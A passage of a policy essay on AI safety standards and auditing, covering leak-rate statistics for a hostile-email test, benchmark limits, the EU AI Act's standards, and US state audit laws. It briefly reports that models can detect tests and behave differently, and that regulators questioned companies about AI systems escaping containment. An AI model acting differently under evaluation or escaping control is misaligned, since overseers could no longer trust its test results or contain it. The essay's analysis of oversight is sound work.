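Under the hypothetical requirement, the email assistant must leak information less than once per 10,000 hostile emails. A laboratory that sends it 500 hostile emails and sees no leak has tested far too few to show that it meets the requirement.

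Let p be the chance of a leak on each email. If the trials are independent, the chance of no leak in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the laboratory rules out any leak rate that would produce a run with no leaks less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate not ruled out, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

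| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The assistant therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if the laboratory plans to tolerate one leak. A human red-teamer who spent half an hour on each of 30,000 attempts would need about eight years of full-time work, so only automated tests can support a claim like this. However, the AI Security Institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

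The calculation also depends on assumptions that often fail for AI systems. The first is that the trials are independent. Suppose the laboratory reaches 30,000 trials by sending 300 different emails 100 times each. If the assistant always falls for certain emails and never for the others, the repeats add no information, so the laboratory effectively has 300 trials and its bound is 1 in 100.

Real models can come close to this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times each on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times. Nearly all its errors were therefore on questions it got wrong every time, so asking again would have revealed almost nothing. Other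 models' answers varied more between runs.

Different models can also share a weakness. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and in one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. A test with only one version of each problem could easily miss or exaggerate such a weakness.

Another assumption is that the test emails resemble those the assistant will receive. Attackers break this assumption by trying variations until one works and then sending it to everybody. The leak rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so the requirement has to specify an attacker, for example an experienced programmer with a week to work on the attack.

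The bound also covers only the version that the laboratory tested, so strictly the count should start again when the developer updates the model or rewrites the assistant's instructions. If the automatic grader detects only half of the leaks, the bound doubles to 6/n. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it.

Finally, the laboratory has to report every attempt. A product whose true leak rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a leak. A company that runs the full test ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such result, and might publish only that one.

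Given these problems, 30,000 trials is the minimum needed to support the claim under favourable conditions. The rule is still useful for spotting claims that can't be right. A company that reports no leaks in testing but doesn't give the number of trials has told its customers very little. One that ran 500 trials hasn't shown a rate below 1 in 10,000, however well it chose the emails.

### Tests that mislead or expire

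An accurate headline score can still mislead buyers. In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to get all four variants of a question right on four runs each, the average for those five fell to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

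The first kind of score is good enough for someone who checks each answer, but a company that wants to process invoices without supervision needs the second.

The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so neither score is an error rate for everyday use. Individual human testers got about 91% of the original questions right.

The exam scores also depend on choices that a standard would have to settle. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score was 35% at a low reasoning effort setting and 68% at the highest. A certifier should test the setting that customers will get, which may well be the cheaper one. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67% to 63%. Counting them this way makes sense for easy questions, but in the email test, refusing to forward the bank statements would be the right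 result.

Tests can also become outdated quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every task and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

If a regulator had tied a legal threshold to this test in the spring, by November the same model could have scored above or below it depending on the setup. The test also could no longer measure improvement on the adapted setup, where the score had already reached 100%.

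A safety test that everyone passes can still be useful. Most kettles pass because manufacturers have learned to make safe kettles. But AI products may also pass because developers have trained them on the test, and the scores look the same in both cases. Testers can check by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If scores drop sharply on the new questions, the old test is no longer reliable. Keeping questions private delays this problem. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions.

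### The European Union's attempt

The EU started at the fifth stage. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells hiring software can't test for "appropriate", so the Act relies on European standards to define the requirement.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, draft the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether each one reflects the Act and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a listed standard are presumed to conform to the Act, which in some cases lets them avoid examination by an outside assessor (a "notified body").

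The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blamed the complexity of the work, requirements that no existing international standard covered, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

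In October 2025 the two bodies gave up some of that consensus to save time. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

In May 2026 the Council and the Parliament amended the Act to postpone companies' deadline for meeting the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. They gave the missing standards as one reason.

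On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to the first standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The rest were still in development that month. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new standard covers a company's processes. It doesn't specify how to measure the accuracy of hiring software or how accurate the software must be.

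Committees that write the remaining standards will have to interpret "appropriate", which is partly a policy decision. If they set a maximum error rate, engineers, many of them from companies that sell AI, will be deciding how much error job applicants must accept; otherwise, each company will set its own limit. The Commission could avoid both outcomes by publishing the level of protection it expects and asking the committees only for ways to measure it.

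In January 2025, a complainant questioned the Commission about the range of experts on the committee and about which transparency rules apply to the standards bodies, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

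### General-purpose models in the EU

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers can meet their duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. The Commission describes the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament points out that it does not bring a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the Code has a good argument that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can still disagree.

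The Code leaves the fourth stage largely to developers. For the most capable models, each company that signs the Code writes its own criteria for deciding whether a serious risk is acceptable, and must justify them. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning but has no official limit to compare it with.

Checking the evidence is also hard. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three campaign groups said that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results and the amount of computing power used.

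Some duties are easier to turn into checks. Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to allocate responsibility for managing serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and provides a detailed checklist. An inspector can confirm in a day or two that someone holds each role and has a budget. This check is useful, but an organisation chart is much easier to inspect than a model's behaviour, so inspectors with limited time may concentrate on the chart.

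The AI Act sets one clear numerical threshold. If developers use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives them extra duties. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but lawmakers chose it because it is relatively easy to check and no one has yet agreed on how to measure danger directly.

A finding about a general-purpose model can also reach the AI Office without waiting for a standard. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not have conflicts of interest with AI developers, and they have to publish declarations of interests. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains how the panel can raise an alarm:

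1. Members come to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. A simple majority approves a "qualified alert", which has to give the facts and the reasons.
3. The Commission can then use the AI Office's powers to investigate the model and seek corrections. It can also formally designate the model as posing systemic risk.

The panel can raise an alert, but the Commission decides what to do, which keeps the estimate of risk separate from the decision about it. The panel has less power to obtain evidence than to raise alerts. A third of its members can ask the AI Office to formally request information from a developer, but the office may refuse. The panel could therefore have trouble gathering the facts for an alert that the office would find inconvenient. Publishing every refusal, with reasons, would reduce that problem.

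The panel has begun by helping to question companies rather than by issuing alerts. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which AI systems escaped control. The companies had to say how often models had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November members were still working out the scope of their first projects, including work on evaluation methods, and it mentions no formal alert.

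### What safety institutes can contribute

The EU's trouble is partly a shortage of people who understand both standards and AI testing. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that government safety institutes could help fill the gap. They have technical staff, already work with one another, and, as public bodies, can represent interests beyond the industry's.

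The need is greatest at ISO and IEC. Their AI committee consists of national standards bodies, which mostly lack deep expertise in AI and consult interested parties in their own countries. Fort warns that this can let industry capture the process, and suggests that safety institutes become the national bodies' main advisers on AI. ISO also raises money by selling standards, so most of them are behind a paywall. This inconveniences engineers and is a bigger problem for journalists who want to know what a safety test involves.

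Fort compares three groups of countries that could write standards together:

| Group | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied countries with safety institutes | Speed and expertise | Other countries may not accept the result | Test methods, management processes and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those allies | Could build trust between the leading developers' governments | Needs strong political backing and excludes most countries | Management processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
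| ISO and IEC | Broad acceptance | Slow, with less AI expertise | Terminology and ways for systems to work together |

The allied group seems the best place to develop test methods, and the international network of institutes made a start in July with its guide to good evaluation practice. Letting the institutes set the thresholds too would be a mistake. Fort recommends that like-minded countries develop the standards that reflect their "risk appetite and values", which is a good reason for ministers to agree on the thresholds. The institutes could still tell ministers what each proposed limit would mean in practice and whether anyone could test for it.

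Even for the work on methods, most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff, and committee meetings would take experts away from testing.

### Standardising early or late

An early standard can entrench a bad method. Companies build their testing around it, certifiers train staff to apply it, and every company that has passed has a reason to defend it. ISO typically considers revising a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. The damage could be worse in the EU, where the presumption of conformity would legally protect a company that passed a poor test.

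If standards come late, companies have to obey a law without knowing what it requires. Careful companies spend money guessing, while others just write a reassuring document, and regulators struggle to prove that any of them has broken the rules. In the EU, the delay has also helped postpone the rules, so people applying for jobs through AI hiring systems will wait longer for protection.

Whether it is worse to set a standard too early or too late probably depends on the product. Researchers have spent many years studying error rates and bias in systems that sort people, so an imperfect standard for hiring software would be better than several more years of requiring only what is "appropriate". Methods for testing dangerous abilities in frontier models still change from month to month, and a formal standard for those tests would probably be out of date by the time the committee finished it.

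A standard could start, though, with the parts of a test that are slow to become outdated. A committee could already specify how to identify a model's version, count trials, report failed attempts, and state the settings and confidence level. A regulator could then compare two companies' results even if the companies had used different tests.

The test questions go out of date fastest, so the standard should not include them. In the email example, the committee could require 30,000 trials with a minimum number of different emails and leave the choice of emails to the research institute, which would replace them every few months. Certifiers would all get each new set on the same day and use it for every company they test until the next set arrives. The policy body would set the limit of 1 in 10,000 in a separate rule with its own review date, so that nobody could loosen the limit while claiming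 only to update the test.

The institute should also be able to declare that a test has expired, since even a recent test can come close to expiring quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 did within eight months. Companies would then have a legal duty but no accepted way to show they meet it, so the policy body should decide beforehand what happens in the meantime. For example, it could let products already on sale keep their status for six months and hold back new ones until the institute supplies a replacement test.

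## Authorising auditors and fixing what they examine

Once a test exists, someone has to run it on each product and report the result. Few governments have the staff to check every AI company themselves, so several are preparing to authorise and supervise private auditors.

A government that delegates safety checks to auditors needs the power to set criteria for them, designate those that qualify, review their work and suspend any that fall short. It also has to decide what auditors examine. Suppose one auditor sends an email assistant 30,000 hostile emails, while another reads the company's security policy and interviews its staff. Both could honestly report that they found no serious problem, and a company free to choose between them would be tempted to choose the second.

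The European Union's notified bodies are the most complete example of this kind of delegation. Under the AI Act, each member state names an authority that examines would-be assessors, designates the competent ones, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and may not advise them. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and the Commission can act if the authority doesn't. Certificates last four or five years at most, and a company that substantially changes its system needs a new assessment.

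The Act and the European standards that support it set the requirements that notified bodies check. Companies that sell hiring software and most other stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products without a notified body. Biometric systems such as face recognition can need one, mainly where the company hasn't fully applied the listed standards. The assessors who already examine medical devices also examine the AI inside them. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models.

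American states have started with the auditors, before anyone has written the standards.

### What California's SB 813 does

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law creates a way for California to recognise good AI auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

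The state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) for their expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the metrics and methods used to assess them.

The agency must develop application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation by 1 January 2028, but it has no deadline for designating anyone.

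Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. In setting its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The company being examined may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The company can therefore still choose and pay its own assessor.

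The suspension procedures have to cover six kinds of problem:

- failing to follow appropriate standards
- misrepresenting something important in an application, audit report or disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity item, which was missing from the July draft, is a sensible addition because an auditor with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target for anyone hoping to steal from all of them.

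The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. It must review its criteria regularly and, where feasible, accept audits that a company has already undergone for a similar purpose.

The provisions for supervising IVOs after designation are weaker. Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting at least a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and lists changes to its governance, funding and application details. The IVO doesn't have to disclose how many systems it assessed, how many had serious problems or whether any later caused harm, so an official reading the reports could easily miss that it had never found anything wrong. The agency could fix much of this by asking for these figures when it writes the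 application requirements.

The last section of SB 813 limits the bill's legal effect. Nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. The state isn't endorsing any AI system, and the agency has to say so prominently on its website.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If a family sues a chatbot maker, for example, the company can present a clean audit, the family can reply that the auditor never examined long conversations with teenagers, and the court weighs both. The law requires the agency to identify standards with the working groups' help but doesn't define when a standard counts as identified, so lawyers will probably argue about which audits qualify.

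### How the state's role shrank

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the state's Attorney General designate private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications and decertify any that stopped meeting their requirements. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

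The presumption was a large reward for a certificate from a private body that also set the requirements, so dropping it was an improvement. Developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and a certifier's mistake would have made it harder for victims to recover damages.

The bill's design had changed by the summer. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses the draft that the committee heard on 1 July. That draft would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have determined whether a system met California law. An advanced safety standard would have identified systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, and IVOs would have specialised in assessing those systems.

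| Decision | July draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| How to judge whether a system meets state law | The commission writes minimum standards | The agency gathers existing standards but doesn't have to write any for AI systems |
| What counts as better than the minimum | The commission writes advanced standards; outside experts may submit proposals | No advanced level |
| Which metrics and methods to use | Auditors apply the commission's standards | Each applicant proposes its own, and the agency takes them into account |
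| Whether the remaining risk is appropriate | The advanced standards must include criteria for this | No criteria required |
| Who qualifies as an IVO | The commission sets the criteria | The agency sets the criteria |

The state chose the auditors but let them decide most of what to measure. One advantage is that auditors can replace an outdated test in a week, while a commission might need a year.

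Letting IVOs choose their own methods also makes results harder to compare. If two IVOs report that two chatbots have "low risk", a hospital choosing between the chatbots can't tell whether the IVOs meant the same thing. Losing the public criteria for appropriate risk matters most, because each IVO will then set its own limit.

The agency can recover some control because the law lists only the minimum that the agency must consider. It could require every IVO to report its tests in the same way and to publish its pass marks.

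### The auditor registry

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), which covers a wider group of auditors. The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

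Auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit against, which standards they apply and what supports their claims of accuracy. They may not audit their own work, take on a client in which they have a compromising interest, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while the audit is under way. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit.

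The auditor has to state in the report what it could not assess and where its access fell short. This is one of the best provisions in either law, because readers who don't know an audit's limits will usually assume it covered more than it did. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Registration is a weaker check than designation. The law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registration, and the website must state that registration isn't an endorsement. The agency mostly relies on complaints, which anyone can submit. It can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

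Even a registry costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The upper figure equals the annual budget of CAISSI, the federal testing centre.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois law requires third-party audits of AI models, a duty that California left out. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits.

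The Act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes these developers as those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Fines under the Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

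The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings.

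These auditors report whether a developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework requirements, and they assess its internal controls. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. A developer with a lenient threshold and good records could therefore do better in the audit than one with a strict threshold that it did not always follow. The Act also defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so most everyday product failures fall outside the audit.

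Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper found no provision giving officials an explicit right to the unredacted version. The bill's public-records clause mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so its drafters apparently expected officials to hold some. A clear right of access would be better, because a developer that chooses its own redactions could remove the passage a regulator most needs.

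Illinois also has no procedure for approving auditors. The Act calls for "demonstrated competence" and audits that follow generally accepted auditing standards, a phrase from financial accounting that has no settled meaning for AI safety. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the Act describes a profession that doesn't exist.

That complaint is fair for now, but a legal duty may help to create the profession, since few firms will train AI auditors before they have customers. Illinois developers could use California's criteria to show that their auditors are competent, but the criteria are due on the same day that developers first need auditors, so they may arrive too late for the first audits.

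### Virginia, Connecticut and the federal draft

Virginia decided to study the idea first. As introduced, its bill would have let IVOs apply for licences from the state's information technology agency, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The law that passed, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead required a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a scheme was feasible and report by 1 November 2026. One question for the commission was whether measurable indicators of risk exist, which is the right thing to ask before licensing people to measure risk. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expected a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study went as intended, according to its October survey, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

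Connecticut chose a pilot, which is part of a broad AI law called SB 5. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (2026) says the governor signed the law on 2 June, while National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) gives 27 May. Under the pilot, the consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A policy institute will then evaluate the results and make recommendations. With so few organisations, the state could compare their methods closely and drop those that don't work before many companies depend on them.

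At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper still described it as a discussion draft in late July. It would both require audits and license auditors, while California and Illinois each do only one of these. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set their standards of practice, review their results and discipline them, and could refer cases to the Attorney General.

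Under the draft, IVOs would judge both whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. That would close the main gap in the Illinois audits. The weakness is that the centre would also evaluate models itself, and developers might be more guarded with testers who could refer them for prosecution. A separate licensing office would avoid this problem, and the centre could advise it on which auditors know how to test a model.

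### The White House accord

The six companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will need auditors much sooner. President Trump and the companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

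The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone knows the standards for the controls they may have to examine. Critics also object that the accord doesn't define a qualified or independent auditor. A company could hire a firm that already advises it on safety and still claim to have kept its promise. The task force could borrow a definition from California or Illinois, whose rules on independence would fit on a page.

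| Scheme | Status | Who has to be audited | Who approves the auditor | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; IVO criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | Nobody under these laws | State agency | IVOs propose their own methods |
| Illinois | Law; audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | Nobody; the developer chooses | The Act's framework requirements and internal controls |
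| Virginia | Law ordering a study, due November 2026 | Nobody | Undecided | Undecided |
| Connecticut | Law creating a pilot | Pilot only | Consumer protection department | State AI and privacy laws |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft as of July 2026 | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Federal centre | Compliance and the adequacy of the framework |
| EU notified bodies | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Makers of some high-risk systems | National authorities | The Act, with supporting standards |
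| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Six companies, by promise | Not specified | Standards for internal controls due January 2027 |

### How much confidence an audit can support

Two competent and honest auditors can reach conclusions of very different strength, depending on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade this strength. The levels rise with the auditors' access to non-public information, the length of the audit and how little the auditors have to take on trust.

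At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of what they know. Their findings support only limited confidence, and this level roughly matches the best outside testing that developers already allow. The second level requires more time and more inside information, and covers the whole company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

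Audits at the third level go deeper and leave a company less room to mislead its auditors. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should work even if the company actively tries to deceive them. Governments would need something like the fourth level before relying on audits to enforce a treaty, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating will not be reassured by documents the rival selected.

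The scale is useful because it separates the strength of an audit from its result. "No serious problems found" means much less after two weeks of prompting a model than after a year inside the company. An Illinois audit might reach the second level if the developer cooperates, since the auditor can see unredacted documents and interview people about internal controls. If the auditor has to read the documents in a locked room without taking notes, the audit may not get much beyond the first level.

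None of the American state laws specifies a level of audit depth. A legislature could set one without choosing any particular test, and auditors could then update their methods while the required depth stayed the same. But a deeper audit doesn't make up for a badly chosen question. An auditor could spend a year confirming that a company follows a framework whose thresholds are far too high.

Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes standards for auditing frontier AI but doesn't carry out audits. This avoids one conflict of interest, because an audit firm that helped to write the standards could favour methods that only it could sell.

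### What the companies and trade associations want

Anthropic has moved from supporting experiments with outside testing to asking for a legal requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes both positions. In 2024 the company expected testing to become compulsory eventually but said it wasn't yet obvious what would be appropriate or effective.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *Policy on the AI exponential* that governments should regulate frontier models as they do aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

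Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law being enacted. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, question the developer, and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. Anthropic also suggested standards and possibly licences for evaluators, with government or pooled funding so that they would not depend on any one developer.

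An evaluator with those rights would be more useful than an Illinois auditor, because it could say that a framework was too weak even if the company followed it fully. Anthropic has an interest in the proposal, since a large developer can afford compulsory testing more easily than a smaller rival. But evaluators could publish criticism of Anthropic as freely as of any other developer, which makes the proposal easier to accept as sincere.

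Amodei's proposal to block releases would still need a public body to decide how much risk is too much.

When Newsom signed the California bills, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments but called the state's laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill.

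Under the Illinois Act, a developer may follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits, according to Wilson Sonsini. The firm adds that the audit requirement may make the Act more exposed to a federal challenge than the laws in California and New York.

Trade associations have been more hostile. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued that California's July draft would add to a patchwork of state schemes, with Ohio considering another, and that the schemes' "best practices" might be technically incompatible. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, listed the pilot among its concerns about uncertainty for developers.

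The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to write standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which can draw on thousands of experts. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rule-making process, with public comment and court review.

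The objection about expertise was a good one, although the European standards bodies had plenty of experts and still missed two deadlines. Dropping the commission answered the objection but did not solve the underlying problem. Companies may now face different methods from each independent verification organisation (IVO) within California, as well as different rules in each state.

In an earlier letter on AB 1405, the chamber, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who are bound by confidentiality and clear standards and face legal consequences for misconduct. The final law provides some of this, including rules on independence and a way to remove bad auditors. It doesn't set the standards itself, and registered auditors only have to follow widely recognised ones "to the extent appropriate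 standards are available".

A state that wants to start before those standards exist could set a short list of questions that every auditor must answer and let auditors choose their methods. For a chatbot, the questions might include how often it gives dangerous advice in long conversations, whether it leaks private data and how quickly the company fixes reported faults. Auditors could compete on how well they answered the questions, but a company couldn't avoid a question by choosing a different auditor.

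## Paying, appointing and rechecking auditors

A fixed list of questions makes it harder for a company to shop for an easy audit, but the auditor can still answer them too leniently. The audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year.

### Why auditors go easy on clients

Suppose an auditing firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the account for another five years. It then finds a serious fault. If an honest report has a 60% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the firm $300,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost $1 million in fines and lost business, softening costs only $50,000. The numbers are hypothetical, but leniency pays whenever

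q × V > c × P

where q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, V is the value of keeping the client, c is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but the pressure can affect small judgements, such as whether to call a fault minor or accept an engineer's explanation. Competition adds to the pressure, because companies that want a clean report will tend to choose lenient firms even if every auditor is sincere. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord, argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

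Each of the usual remedies changes part of the sum.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A harsh report no longer loses the client (lowers q) | Needs several qualified auditors |
| Payment from a central fund | The company can't withhold or cut the fee (lowers q) | Somebody has to set and collect a levy |
| Fixed fees | Auditors can't win work by offering a cheap, shallow audit | A fee that is too low makes every audit shallow |
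| Rechecks by a second party | Exposure becomes more likely (raises c) | The second party needs the same access |
| Rotation | The account is worth less because it will end anyway (lowers V) | The new auditor has to learn the company from scratch |
| Liability for negligent audits | Exposure costs more (raises P) | Lawsuits are slow and hard to win |
| Ban on advising audit clients | The auditor has no consulting income to protect (lowers V) | Excludes some firms with useful expertise |

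The United States tightened its rules for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of listed American companies from most consulting for their audit clients, required them to replace the lead partner on each audit after five years, and created a board to inspect them.

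Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, so an industry can function this way, but it needs a lot of supervision. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

### The Gujarat experiment

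The strongest evidence on these remedies comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain factories to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator.

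Their sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 of them under a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
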